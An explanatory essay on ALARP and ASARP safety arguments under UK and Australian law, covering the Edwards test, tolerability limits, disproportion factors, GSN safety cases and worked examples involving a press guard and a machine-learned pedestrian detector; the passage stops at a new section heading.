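# ALARP and ASARP safety arguments for machine-learning components

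## What ALARP requires, and what a safety case is

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the standard of risk control in British health and safety law. A risk is ALARP once the cost, time or trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. Engineers who have to show that a chemical plant or a vehicle meets the standard usually do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Some claim instead that the system is "as safe as reasonably practicable" (ASARP), which is the same test expressed in terms of safety rather than risk. This reasoning developed around machinery and software whose designers could specify correct behaviour. It is harder to apply to a component that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody can write that behaviour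 down in full, and the component's error rate is often not well known.

### The duty and the Edwards test

The duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 obliges every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists shorten to SFAIRP. Section 3 extends the duty to people outside the firm whom its work may put at risk. A company running driverless shuttles would owe the first duty to its maintenance staff and the second to pedestrians along the route. Neither section sets a numerical level of risk. Section 40 reverses the usual burden of proof, so an employer facing prosecution has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An employer who never considered doing more therefore has little defence.

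The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from an earlier case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The side had no timber support and hid a slippery face where a fossilised tree had not bound with the rock around it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on the owner to keep the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. As the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr explains in *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), the owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The Board argued that nothing had given warning of the defect, and that if this roadway needed lining then so did every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal did not accept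 that the only choice was between lining every roadway and lining none. The owner had to work out which roadways needed support, and the Board had not done so.

Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner should have weighed the risk, before the accident, against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may decline the measure only if there is a gross disproportion, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of the 1974 Act, bases its rule on these two judgments. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

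Later cases show that what is reasonably practicable depends heavily on local facts. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (Gilles, 2002) describes *McCarthy v Coldair* (1951), in which an electrician fell when a ten-foot ladder slipped. Lord Justice Denning thought that posting a man at the foot of every ladder would burden industry out of proportion to the risk. But this ladder stood on a semi-glazed floor where slipping was likely, so posting a man at the foot or placing a heavy object against it was reasonably practicable. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a negligence case that the courts decided by similar balancing, a flood left an oily film on a factory floor and the employer ran out of sawdust to cover it. The courts did not expect the employer to send the whole night shift home.

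In UK usage, SFAIRP and ALARP are in effect two names for the same test. The Act and many regulations use the term SFAIRP, while risk specialists use ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats them as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the wording of the relevant legislation. Some Australian engineers hold that they are different tests.

### Tolerability limits

HSE places the Edwards test within a wider scheme, published in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, that divides risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are at the top, and HSE rules them out whatever the benefits of the activity, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom, and are of the size people treat as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region is in between, where people put up with a risk to get some benefit. The two boundaries between the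 regions are the tolerability limits, which HSE gives for the risk of death as yearly figures for an individual.

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to people who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks. The upper limits come from its work on nuclear power stations, and the tolerability document now hosted by ONR, the nuclear regulator, explicitly cautions that they do not apply to every industry. The limits are also rarely restrictive. In 1999/2000 the fatality rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. An operator therefore reveals very little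 about a risk by reporting only that it is below the upper limit.

ALARP applies in all three regions, and a risk in the middle region is not automatically ALARP, though people often get both points wrong. The Act does not divide risks into regions, and its duty to do what is reasonably practicable covers a risk of one in ten million just as it covers one in two thousand. HSE would not usually ask for more in the bottom region unless reasonably practicable measures are available, but it says duty holders must still reduce risks wherever they reasonably can. HSE has not always been consistent about this. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, it assumed that an operator with a broadly acceptable risk who followed good practice needed to do nothing more, though obvious and cheap measures deserved at least some thought.

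The second mistake is probably the more dangerous one, because "tolerable" sounds unconditional. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is ALARP. An operator whose workers face a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 has not met the duty if it has failed to fit a cheap and effective guard.

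### Showing that a risk is ALARP

Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. The duty holder compares what it does with recognised good practice, meaning standards for controlling risk that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law for that kind of case. Whoever set the standard has already weighed risk against cost, so a firm that follows it need not do so again, although HSE says the legal duty remains. A firm that uses different measures has to show that they are at least as effective.

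Good practice in this sense is narrower than common practice. In the early 1950s, window cleaners usually stood on the sill and held on to the sash. When one of them fell, his employers argued that this was customary in the trade. According to Gilles's account of *Christmas v General Cleaning Contractors*, the House of Lords still found against them, because a quick test of the sash and a wedge would have removed the danger. The most cautious firm in an industry does not set the standard for the rest either. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a few companies' stricter controls until it has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice.

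Where the technology is new, existing good practice may not cover it fully. The duty holder then follows good practice as far as it applies and argues the rest from first principles. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites framed this as two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? The operator answers with a list of candidate measures and a reason for declining each one not adopted. Sometimes the reason is clear without figures, as when the cost is very high and the gain marginal.

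If the matter is less clear, the operator may turn to cost-benefit analysis, which puts both sides into money. Write *C* for the cost of a measure and *B* for the value of the harm it would prevent. The disproportion factor, *D*, is the number by which cost must exceed benefit before the operator may refuse:

refuse the measure only if *C* / *B* > *D*

*D* is 1 in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP it is higher and rises with the risk. No court has set its value, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE records rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

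HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* contains a worked example. A chemical plant has 25 years of life left, and analysts put the chance of a certain explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At HSE's 2003 values (£1,336,800 for a death, £207,200 for a permanent injury, and so on down) that is about £37.1 million of harm. The benefit of removing the risk altogether is

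*B* = £37.1 million × 0.00001 a year × 25 years ≈ £9,283

With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. Suppose a measure that would eliminate the explosion costs £60,000 (an invented figure). Under ALARP the company has to adopt it, even though an economist would reject it for costing more than six times what it is worth.

The benefit looks small against twenty deaths because the explosion is so unlikely, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of that likelihood. Suppose the measure costs £150,000, also an invented figure. The ratio is about 16 and the company refuses. If the true chance of an explosion is three times the estimate, the benefit rises to £27,850, the ratio falls to about 5, and the company should have paid. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the extreme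 value, HSE does not consider a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty to be compelling evidence against the measure.

The firm's size and finances do not affect what counts as reasonably practicable. If several options are reasonably practicable, the firm must choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, even if a slightly less protective one is much cheaper. A cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, and it can justify departing from good practice only if the alternative is at least as effective. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own as a demonstration of ALARP.

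Whether *D* should exceed 1 is open to dispute. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* starts from the conflict between conventional social cost-benefit analysis, which approves a safety improvement only when its benefits at least equal its cost, and gross disproportion, which requires some improvements that fail that test. The obvious objection is that the extra money might save more lives elsewhere. HSE replies partly that, when it considers whether a railway operator should invest in safety, it cannot ask whether the health service would make better use of the money, because that is a question for government. HSE's other reason seems stronger here. Risk estimates are imprecise and underestimates lead to deaths, so a factor above 1 leaves some room for error on the safe side. This allowance is crude, however, and nobody derived the 3 or the 10 from a measurement of how wrong risk estimates tend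 to be.

### Safety cases, argument patterns and GSN

The duty holder has to prove that the risk is ALARP, so critics need to be able to inspect the reasoning. In some hazardous industries the operator must submit a safety case, and HSE can reject it if the risk from the chosen design is not ALARP. Kelly and McDermid write in *Safety Case Patterns* that a safety case exists to make an argument, namely that running the system under stated conditions is safe enough. Test reports and hazard analyses provide evidence for that argument, but the safety case must also state which claim each one supports, and on what assumptions.

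Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed, is a diagram language for doing this. It has symbols for claims (which GSN calls goals), for the strategy that breaks a claim into smaller ones, for context, assumptions and justifications, and for evidence (which GSN calls solutions). Kelly and McDermid illustrate it with a simplified control system, whose top three claims run roughly as follows:

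- The control system is safe.
  - The developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards.
  - The developers wrote the software to an integrity level, a grade of development rigour, that suits those hazards.

The lower two claims support the first. Context symbols beside them point to the list of hazards, the tolerability targets and the guidelines for each integrity level. The hazard claim splits into three claims, which are that the first hazard has been eliminated, that the second has a probability below one in a million a year, and that the third has a probability below one in a thousand a year. The evidence is at the bottom of the diagram and includes a fault tree analysis (which traces how combinations of faults could lead to a hazard) and a formal verification. This layout lets a reader challenge each part of the argument separately. For example, if the hazard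 list is incomplete, the system may be unsafe even if everything under the hazard claim is true.

Many safety cases share the same argument structure, and engineers used to reuse it by copying text from the last project. Kelly and McDermid object that an assumption that held for the old system can fail unnoticed for the new one. They propose argument patterns instead, which are reusable templates of claims, reasoning steps and evidence slots, with blanks such as {System X} and {Function Y} for the particulars. One of their patterns supports "{System X} is safe" with a claim "{Function Y} is safe" for each safety-related function. It also requires a claim that the functions are independent or that their interactions are not hazardous, which an engineer copying text might leave out. Each pattern comes with notes on its intent and on where it does and does not apply. In 1997, Kelly wrote a pattern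 for ALARP that sorts hazards by level of risk and uses a different argument for each group.

### Machine-learning components

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system that learned its behaviour from data. To build a pedestrian detector for a vehicle, for example, engineers collect camera images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training procedure adjusts the detector's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs agree with the marks on most of the images. Once installed, the detector receives images that nobody has marked. The rest of the vehicle, such as the braking system and perhaps a radar, may be conventional.

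Engineers usually judge conventional software by whether it meets its specification, which states the right output for every input. A single rule, such as "open the valve whenever the pressure exceeds a set value", can cover an unlimited number of cases. Engineers can test the program against that rule and can sometimes prove that it complies, which is called formal verification.

Nobody has such a line for the detector. "Report every pedestrian within fifty metres" is a sensible requirement, but it describes the street, and the detector receives an array of pixel values. To check whether the detector meets the requirement, an engineer would need a rule that identifies every array showing a pedestrian, including one half hidden by a van or crouching to tie a shoe. Anyone who had that rule could program it directly instead of training a detector. The marked images are used in place of this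 rule. They define the right answer only for the images in the collection, and they inherit any disagreement among the people who marked them, such as whether somebody pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

Engineers can still specify parts of the detector's behaviour. For example, they can require it to answer within a tenth of a second, or to give the same answer when an image becomes slightly brighter, and they can check both. Conventional specifications also have gaps, and some accidents begin there, but the gap in the detector's specification concerns its main task, finding pedestrians, which the safety case needs to claim it does. Reading the code does not help much either, since the same program would run whether the training had gone well or badly.

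Engineers can run the detector on images from its operating domain and count its mistakes. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which they mean to use the detector and for which their evidence holds. The count gives an estimate of the detector's failure rate, which is the probability, each time it is used, that its output is wrong in a way that can contribute to harm. A numerical ALARP argument depends on this estimate to help determine where the vehicle's risk lies against the tolerability limits, and to calculate *B* for every further safety measure the operator might have to buy.

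## The ALARP argument pattern, claim by claim

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the ALARP argument pattern in February 1997. Kelly and McDermid printed it as the appendix to their paper on argument patterns, and the Safety Critical Systems Club, an association of safety engineers, now lists it in an online catalogue. The club warns that some of the catalogue needs updating to the current version of GSN, though the approach is still usable. Kelly intended the pattern as a framework for arguing that engineers have dealt sufficiently with a system's identified risks. It starts from a list of hazards and contains no argument that the list is complete.

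### The claims, their context and their evidence

The pattern sorts hazards into three classes and makes a different claim about each. Kelly calls the classes intolerable, tolerable and negligible, which correspond to HSE's unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. Slightly reworded, the structure is:

- The developers have addressed the system's hazards in accordance with the ALARP principle.
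  - The system contains no intolerable risks.
    - For each hazard that once posed an intolerable risk, the developers have either eliminated the hazard or reduced its risk to a tolerable level.
  - Every tolerable risk is as low as reasonably practicable. For each hazard in this class:
    - The hazard is necessarily present, because it comes with some benefit.
    - The developers have taken measures to reduce its risk.
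    - Any further reduction would require disproportionate expense.
  - The risk from every remaining hazard is negligible.

Some hazards need more than one of these claims. If the developers reduce an intolerable risk to a tolerable level, they still have to show that the remaining risk is ALARP, just as they would for a risk that was tolerable from the start.

The claims mean little without their context, a hazard list and four definitions. The list must give each hazard's level of risk. Three of the definitions set the boundaries of the risk classes. A project that grades its risks from A to D might call A intolerable, B and C tolerable, and D negligible. Kelly warns against leaving gaps between the classes, since a hazard that fell into a gap would get no argument. He also warns against definitions that are hard to apply to the list. For example, a limit in deaths per year is of little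 use if the list grades hazards only as "high" or "low". The fourth definition is of "disproportionate". Without an agreed definition, teams may put very different amounts of effort into risks of the same size.

The evidence required also depends on the class of risk. If the developers never found an intolerable risk, the hazard log (the project's record of hazards) is enough to support the claim that there are none. For a tolerable risk, they have to state the measures they took and provide some evidence that further measures would not be worth the cost. For a negligible risk, they need a risk analysis, which will probably focus on how unlikely the harm is.

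In two places the pattern is looser than British law. Kelly describes the definition of "disproportionate" as a definition of cost-effectiveness. A developer who took this literally might stop once costs exceeded benefits, whereas the law requires further spending until costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. Kelly also says it would not make sense to force a risk below the level defined as negligible, but the legal duty covers negligible risks too. It is therefore safer to make the claims about measures and disproportion for these risks as well, though a sentence on each will often do.

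### The argument as five premises

Some of the argument's assumptions are in Kelly's context boxes, and others are implicit in the wording of his claims. They are easier to test as premises:

1. The duty holder has identified every hazard.
2. The duty holder has estimated the risk from each hazard correctly.
3. No risk exceeds the upper tolerability limit.
4. The duty holder considered every option for reducing the risks.
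5. Every option the duty holder rejected would have cost grossly more than it was worth.

The conclusion is that the system's risk is ALARP, provided that the duty holder has adopted every option it did not reject.

**Complete identification.** If a hazard is missing from the list, the rest of the argument does not address it. After the RAF lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The usual reply, which is fair as an account of the law, is that the duty covers only reasonably foreseeable risks, so the duty holder has to show that it searched competently, not that it found everything. The safety case therefore needs an argument about the search, which Kelly's pattern lacks. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly address the same gap by stating in their top-level software pattern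 the assumption that all system hazards have been correctly identified. They accept it only if engineers demonstrate it elsewhere, at the level of the whole system. A duty holder using the ALARP pattern could also state this assumption and support it with an argument about who searched, by what method and with which accident records.

**Correct estimates.** A site may have several estimates of the same risk. Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, describe a chemical operator whose teams assess overlapping scenarios in a hazard identification study, a quantified risk assessment and several other exercises, probably with inconsistent results. They think clarity matters more than consistency, so the operator should make clear which assessment its decision relies on. Defenders of the pattern can also reply that an estimate only has to be good enough to put the hazard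 in the right class and to choose between options, and that cautious figures cover the remaining doubt. This reply works for many measures, but not for those that reduce one risk and increase another. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013), in *Interpreting ALARP*, give the example of a submarine on which a measure against fire may increase the risk of drowning. Designers who exaggerate the fire risk to be cautious may then accept too much risk of drowning.

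**The upper limit.** The tolerability limits apply to a person's total yearly risk, but the pattern sorts hazards one at a time. A hypothetical worker might face ten hazards, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of killing him. Each hazard is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, but his total risk is about 1 in 500, twice the limit. Checking the total as well would catch this. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021) requires criteria that work for both individual accidents and the whole system. It also warns project teams against changing the criteria when a system fails to meet them. If a risk remains above the limit after every reasonably practicable measure, the team may have to redesign part of the system or accept a less capable one.

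**From individual hazards to the whole system.** Even if all the claims about individual hazards are true, the system's overall risk may not be ALARP. Menon and colleagues analysed real cases from several industries and found that arguments commonly infer the second from the first, typically without justifying it. The inference can fail when one measure reduces the risk from several hazards. Suppose a measure costs £50,000 and would prevent £6,000 worth of harm from each of three hazards. The ratio of cost to benefit is 8.3 for each hazard alone, but 2.8 for all three together. With a disproportion factor of 3, an engineer who assesses the hazards separately will reject the measure each time, although the duty holder ought to buy it. Rushton and Finch's answer is to count all the benefits of each measure, including those outside the discussion in which somebody proposed it. That deals with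 shared costs, but not with shared safeguards. If several hazards rely on the same operator as a safeguard and occur together, the operator may not have enough attention for any of them.

### Why the last two premises are hard to support

Premises 4 and 5 both say that something does not exist. According to premise 4, there is no worthwhile option that the duty holder overlooked, and according to premise 5, there is no worthwhile option among those it turned down. The definition that Menon and colleagues give for ALARP has the same form. In lightly adapted notation, a design with risk *R* and cost *C* is ALARP if there is no other design, with a lower risk *R′* and a cost *C′*, for which

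*C′* ≤ *C*, or (*R* − *R′*) / (*C′* − *C*) ≥ *f*

Here *f* is the smallest reduction in risk per pound that makes the safer design compulsory. If *V* is the money value of one unit of risk, the benefit of changing designs is *V*(*R* − *R′*). The change is compulsory if its extra cost is at most this benefit times the disproportion factor *D* or, equivalently, if the reduction in risk per pound is at least 1/(*DV*). So *f* = 1/(*DV*).

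The words "no other design" make the claim hard to support, because there is no limit to the number of possible designs and the engineers compare only the few they have thought of. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this finite set may not include an ALARP design, and assume for their definition that it does. One good design that the engineers missed would refute the claim, so they cannot prove it by examining any number of bad ones. Even the options they know about can be combined in many ways. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, duty holders should consider partial options and combinations. Ten candidate measures that can each be adopted or left out give 1,023 possible packages.

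An inspector can check the claim that the developers have taken measures to reduce the risk by examining and testing those measures, such as a fitted guard, but has nothing comparable to examine when nobody thought of an option.

The usual reply is that the law requires a reasonable search, and a search can leave evidence. For instance, the UK Ministry of Defence procedure prompts a project to consider whether it could eliminate the hazard, make its triggering events rarer, use more reliable equipment, add a protective system, improve alarms and operating procedures, or separate pieces of equipment so that they do not fail together. ONR wants the search to begin with the safest option and work down. A team that has answered such questions in writing has shown that it looked, and an outsider can test the result by trying to name an option the team missed. This is probably the most anyone can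 offer in support of premise 4. The Ministry adds that a project whose safety committee does not actively look for further measures can claim ALARP only by complying with good practice, which may be a weak and inappropriate justification.

Premise 5 also depends on which version of a measure the duty holder rejected. A duty holder that prices only the most expensive version has not shown that a plainer one would cost too much. HSE therefore allows only costs that are necessary and sufficient for reducing the risk, with "no gold plating or deluxe measures". If lost production is a large part of the cost, the duty holder should also show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the conclusion.

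Both premises can also become false later. The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* describes a duty to keep possible measures under review, since new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A measure correctly rejected in 2015 may need to be reconsidered once the equipment becomes cheaper.

### A worked example: a machine guard

Kelly lists only one known use of his pattern, a safety argument for an industrial press, and he left the space for examples blank. A press is a convenient example because the hazard is familiar and its behaviour is well understood. The figures below are invented unless a source is named.

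One operator works at a press that shapes metal parts. The hazard is that the press closes while he is reaching into it, and the estimated frequency of a fatal accident is 2 in 10,000 a year. This is between the two tolerability limits for workers, so the owner must support three claims.

| Claim | For the press | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is necessarily present | The press has to close with great force to shape the metal | Design specification |
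| The owner has taken measures | A fixed guard, controls that need both hands, operator training | Drawings, inspection and training records |
| Further reduction would be disproportionate | The owner rejected an interlocked guard, which stops the press whenever somebody opens it | The calculation below |

The interlocked guard would halve the frequency of a fatal accident, to 1 in 10,000 a year, over the 20 years of life the press has left. It would cost £30,000. At £2 million for each fatality prevented, the benefit is

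*B* = (0.0002 − 0.0001) × 20 × £2,000,000 = £4,000

and the ratio of cost to benefit is 30,000 / 4,000 = 7.5. With a disproportion factor of 3 the owner may refuse the guard, and with a factor of 10 the owner has to fit it. The Sizewell B figure for workers favours the owner, but it is only a rule of thumb. Kelly's pattern has a place for the definition of "disproportionate" and offers no help in choosing it, although in this example the choice decides the outcome.

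The £2 million is a round figure. A real analysis should use the current official value, which is in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book*, in the table of average values for each casualty prevented. The Ministry of Defence suggests about £1 million, but concedes that the subject is emotive and that no authoritative guidance is available. For this press, any value from £1.5 million up to just under £5 million leads to the same two conclusions as £2 million. HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 is below that range and raises the ratio to 11.2, so an owner who used it could refuse the guard even with a factor of 10.

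Even with a factor of 3, the owner's refusal is not very secure, because the ratio of 7.5 exceeds the factor by less than HSE's allowance for uncertain inputs. If fatal accidents are really 2.5 times as frequent as the owner thinks, both with and without the new guard, the benefit is £10,000 and the ratio falls to exactly 3, so the owner can no longer refuse.

The calculation also leaves out injuries, and HSE expects a firm to count every benefit. Suppose the press would cause 20 permanently disabling injuries for each death, and the guard would halve those too. The guard would then prevent an average of 0.04 such injuries over 20 years. At HSE's 2003 value of £207,200 each, this adds about £8,300 to the benefit, bringing it to about £12,300. The ratio is now 2.4, so the owner has to fit the guard whichever factor is used. In this case, omitting injuries matters more than any plausible error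 in the value of a life.

None of these corrections would reveal an option that the owner never considered. Suppose a light curtain, which stops the press when a hand breaks a beam of light, would reduce the risk by the same amount for £8,000. Its ratio is 2 if we count only deaths. The owner should have installed it, even if the calculation for the interlocked guard was correct.

### Evidence assembled after the decisions

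Engineers often put together the ALARP argument after they have made the decisions it is supposed to justify. *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design* (Stephens and Round, 2017) describes several engineering projects that had no record of safety-related design decisions when the ALARP assessment began. The safety team had to search through unrelated documents and work out the arguments with the engineers. If a decision did not look ALARP, the team could not by then seriously consider alternatives without endangering the schedule. The original designers might also resist any suggestion that they had chosen wrongly.

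This is partly because a formal risk assessment needs a fairly complete design, so it usually comes near the end of a project, when many of the important choices are already fixed. Stephens and Round give the example of choosing a fluid to carry waste heat around an oil and gas plant. Steam, pressurised water, oils and glycols differ in pressure, toxicity and flammability. The usual assessment would start from a detailed process design, which the engineers cannot produce until they have chosen the fluid.

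The delay also distorts premise 5, because the cost of a measure depends on when the owner prices it. Suppose the interlocked guard would have cost £6,000 if the owner had specified it when ordering the press. Its ratio, counting deaths alone, would have been 1.5, and the owner would have had to buy it with either factor. After installation the guard costs £30,000, and with a factor of 3 the owner can refuse it. The later calculation may be accurate, but it justifies the refusal with a higher cost that the owner caused by not pricing the guard earlier.

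Late evidence also creates a legal problem. The Edwards test requires the weighing to be done before the accident, and Rushton and Finch suggest that, on a strict reading, only a defence prepared beforehand will help the accused. A reader of the safety case also cannot easily tell a faithful reconstruction from an excuse. Late evidence can still be true, since the designers may have considered the alternatives properly without writing anything down. On old plants, reconstruction may be the only choice, because the original reasoning often survives only in the drawings and the equipment.

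A record made at the time would largely settle the matter, and it can be short. Stephens and Round tried a one-table register with columns for a reference number, the topic, the source, the options considered, a summary of the argument, the decision and any actions that followed. The Ministry of Defence also wants the record to include the people consulted and the criteria applied. The entry for the press would be dated before the order and would list both the interlocked guard and the light curtain. It would give the estimates of cost and frequency and their sources, the disproportion factor and the reason for choosing it, and the decision-maker's name. It should also state what would reopen the question. For example, if the owner had rejected the guard because the press had only five years left, a decision to keep it running for another fifteen would invalidate the argument.

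Stephens and Round tested their register on one design project at Amec Foster Wheeler, an engineering contractor where Round worked. Engineers outside the safety team raised about 70% of the safety-related decisions, and only 11% of the items needed a detailed assessment. The project had adopted the inherently safest option wherever it was possible to identify one. The results compared well with those of two other oil and gas projects, but those projects were at later stages of design, and Stephens and Round accept that such a comparison can never be definitive. The engineers seldom followed the written procedure exactly. They tended to raise issues as informal questions or mention them in study reports, so the register still depended on safety staff noticing relevant decisions and recording them.

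## How an ASARP claim differs from an ALARP claim

Kelly's ALARP pattern makes separate claims about separate hazards, whereas an ASARP claim is about the safety of the whole system. This difference could matter a good deal for a component that removes some dangers and adds others. But ASARP has no settled published definition, and the Safety Critical Systems Club's catalogue has no pattern for it. The full phrase appears as a heading in a Scottish Law Commission paper on automated vehicles, under the question "How safe is safe enough?" The definition of ASARP below and the comparison based on it are therefore a reconstruction.

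Engineers make claims about the safety of whole systems using terms other than ASARP. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its operational life, and leaves each project to define that phrase. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) uses "acceptably safe". A project could use the ASARP test to define either phrase.

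In *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), MISRA, a consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle electronics and software, makes the top claim that "all appropriate measures have been taken" to prevent harm to people. The working group deliberately left risk out of the top claim. It explains appropriate measures as compliance with legislation, workplace rules and engineering standards. A developer could therefore support the claim without asking whether a further measure was worth its cost, which an ASARP claim would not allow.

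### A working definition

A system is ASARP if the duty holder has adopted every safer design except those whose extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. Let *H* be the harm expected from the system in a year, in money, added up over every hazard and everyone at risk. Suppose an alternative design would lower this total to *H′* at an extra yearly cost *C*. The duty holder may refuse it only if

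*C* / (*H* − *H′*) > *D*

where *D* is the disproportion factor. An engineer who argues ALARP one hazard at a time uses the same rule, but counts only the reduction in harm from that hazard.

For a measure that affects a single hazard, the ALARP and ASARP calculations are identical. ASARP is stricter when a measure reduces several risks at once, because the benefits are added together, and more lenient when a measure reduces one risk but increases another, because the new harm counts against the measure.

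| | ALARP, one hazard at a time | ASARP |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the claim | The risk remaining from each hazard | The safety of the whole system |
| Need for a risk estimate | To put each hazard in a risk class | Sometimes a ranking of designs is enough |
| Comparison of options | Each measure against one hazard | Complete designs against each other |
| Safety benefits of a new component | Easy to leave out | Part of the total |

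The left-hand column describes a common way of arguing ALARP, but it may not describe ALARP itself. Australian engineers have debated much the same question about SFAIRP.

### SFAIRP and ALARP in Australian rail law

Australia's Rail Safety National Law obliges railway operators to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable, but many people in the industry talk about ALARP. The national rail safety regulator, ONRSR, takes the view in *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) that the duty and the ALARP framework "generally both call for the same tests". It accepts that they differ legally, since a court will use whichever term is in the legislation. Australia's offshore petroleum regulations use ALARP, for example. The UK Ministry of Defence (2019) gives a similar warning about legal proceedings in Britain.

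Section 46 of the rail law supports the regulator's view. It defines the duty to "ensure safety" as eliminating risks so far as is reasonably practicable and minimising the rest, even though the phrase sounds like a duty about the whole railway. It is hard to see how an operator could ensure safety in this sense without reducing individual risks, or the reverse.

A better argument for a difference concerns how people use ALARP. An operator can misuse the three risk regions by finding that a risk falls in the bottom one and doing nothing more to reduce it. Section 47 of the rail law makes this harder to justify, because operators must assess the risk and the available ways of reducing it before they consider cost. ONRSR tells operators to be cautious with ALARP guidance written for other legal systems, and expects them to minimise even the risks they have classed as broadly acceptable. But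 British law requires that too, so changing the name would correct the misuse only if operators also changed what they did.

### A detector that lowers one risk and raises another

The same question arises for ASARP. Suppose the operator of a driverless shuttle is considering a new machine-learned pedestrian detector that would miss fewer pedestrians than the existing radar but raise more false alarms. Each false alarm makes the shuttle brake sharply, which can throw standing passengers to the floor. The operator could also program the shuttle to brake more gently when the detector is unsure. Any figures given for this example are invented.

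| Design | Extra cost a year | Harm to pedestrians | Harm to passengers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing radar | none | £50,000 | £5,000 | £55,000 |
| New detector | £50,000 | £20,000 | £15,000 | £35,000 |
| New detector, gentler braking | £52,000 | £21,000 | £7,000 | £28,000 |

This example uses a disproportion factor of 2, the rule of thumb for low risks to the public, and leaves gentler braking aside for now. For the pedestrian hazard alone, the detector costs £50,000 and prevents £30,000 of harm. The ratio is 1.7, which is below 2, so the operator must fit the detector. But once it is fitted, the risk to passengers is not ALARP, because removing it would reduce that risk by £10,000 a year and save money. The design therefore fails to satisfy the claims about both hazards, with or without the detector.

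Adding up the harm removes the contradiction. The detector prevents £20,000 of harm overall and the ratio is 2.5, so the operator may refuse it. But the detector and gentler braking together prevent £27,000 of harm for £52,000, a ratio of 1.9, so the operator must adopt both. An operator who had already rejected the detector on its own might never have considered the combination.

Both ASARP and a careful ALARP argument give the better answers here. ONRSR regards a control as suitable only if it "does not introduce new and higher risks", so an operator has to look at side effects. ONR wants duty holders to consider combinations of measures, as the previous section described.

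The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. The new detector makes pedestrians safer partly by increasing the risk to passengers, and *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) includes this kind of risk transfer among the ethical factors in justifying a design. An operator who relies on the total should still check each person's risk against the upper tolerability limit. *D* is also harder to choose, because HSE's rules of thumb depend on who is at risk and how great the risk is. If the people who gain and the people who lose fall into different groups, no single factor obviously applies to the total.

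Hawkins and colleagues note that the new risks of autonomous operation have to be traded off against its potential safety benefits. Those benefits help to justify installing the detector, but they do not excuse the operator from reducing risk further. Suppose the detector is already in service and the operator refuses to adopt gentler braking. Total harm is still £20,000 below the old level, but the refusal is indefensible because £2,000 would prevent a further £7,000 of harm. ASARP is therefore more demanding than a comparison with the old system. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest judging acceptable risk by whether a learning system is "globally at least equivalent" to a conventional system or a human. Without gentler braking, the shuttle would pass that test on its total harm but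 would not be ASARP.

### A component of unknown risk with a safer alternative

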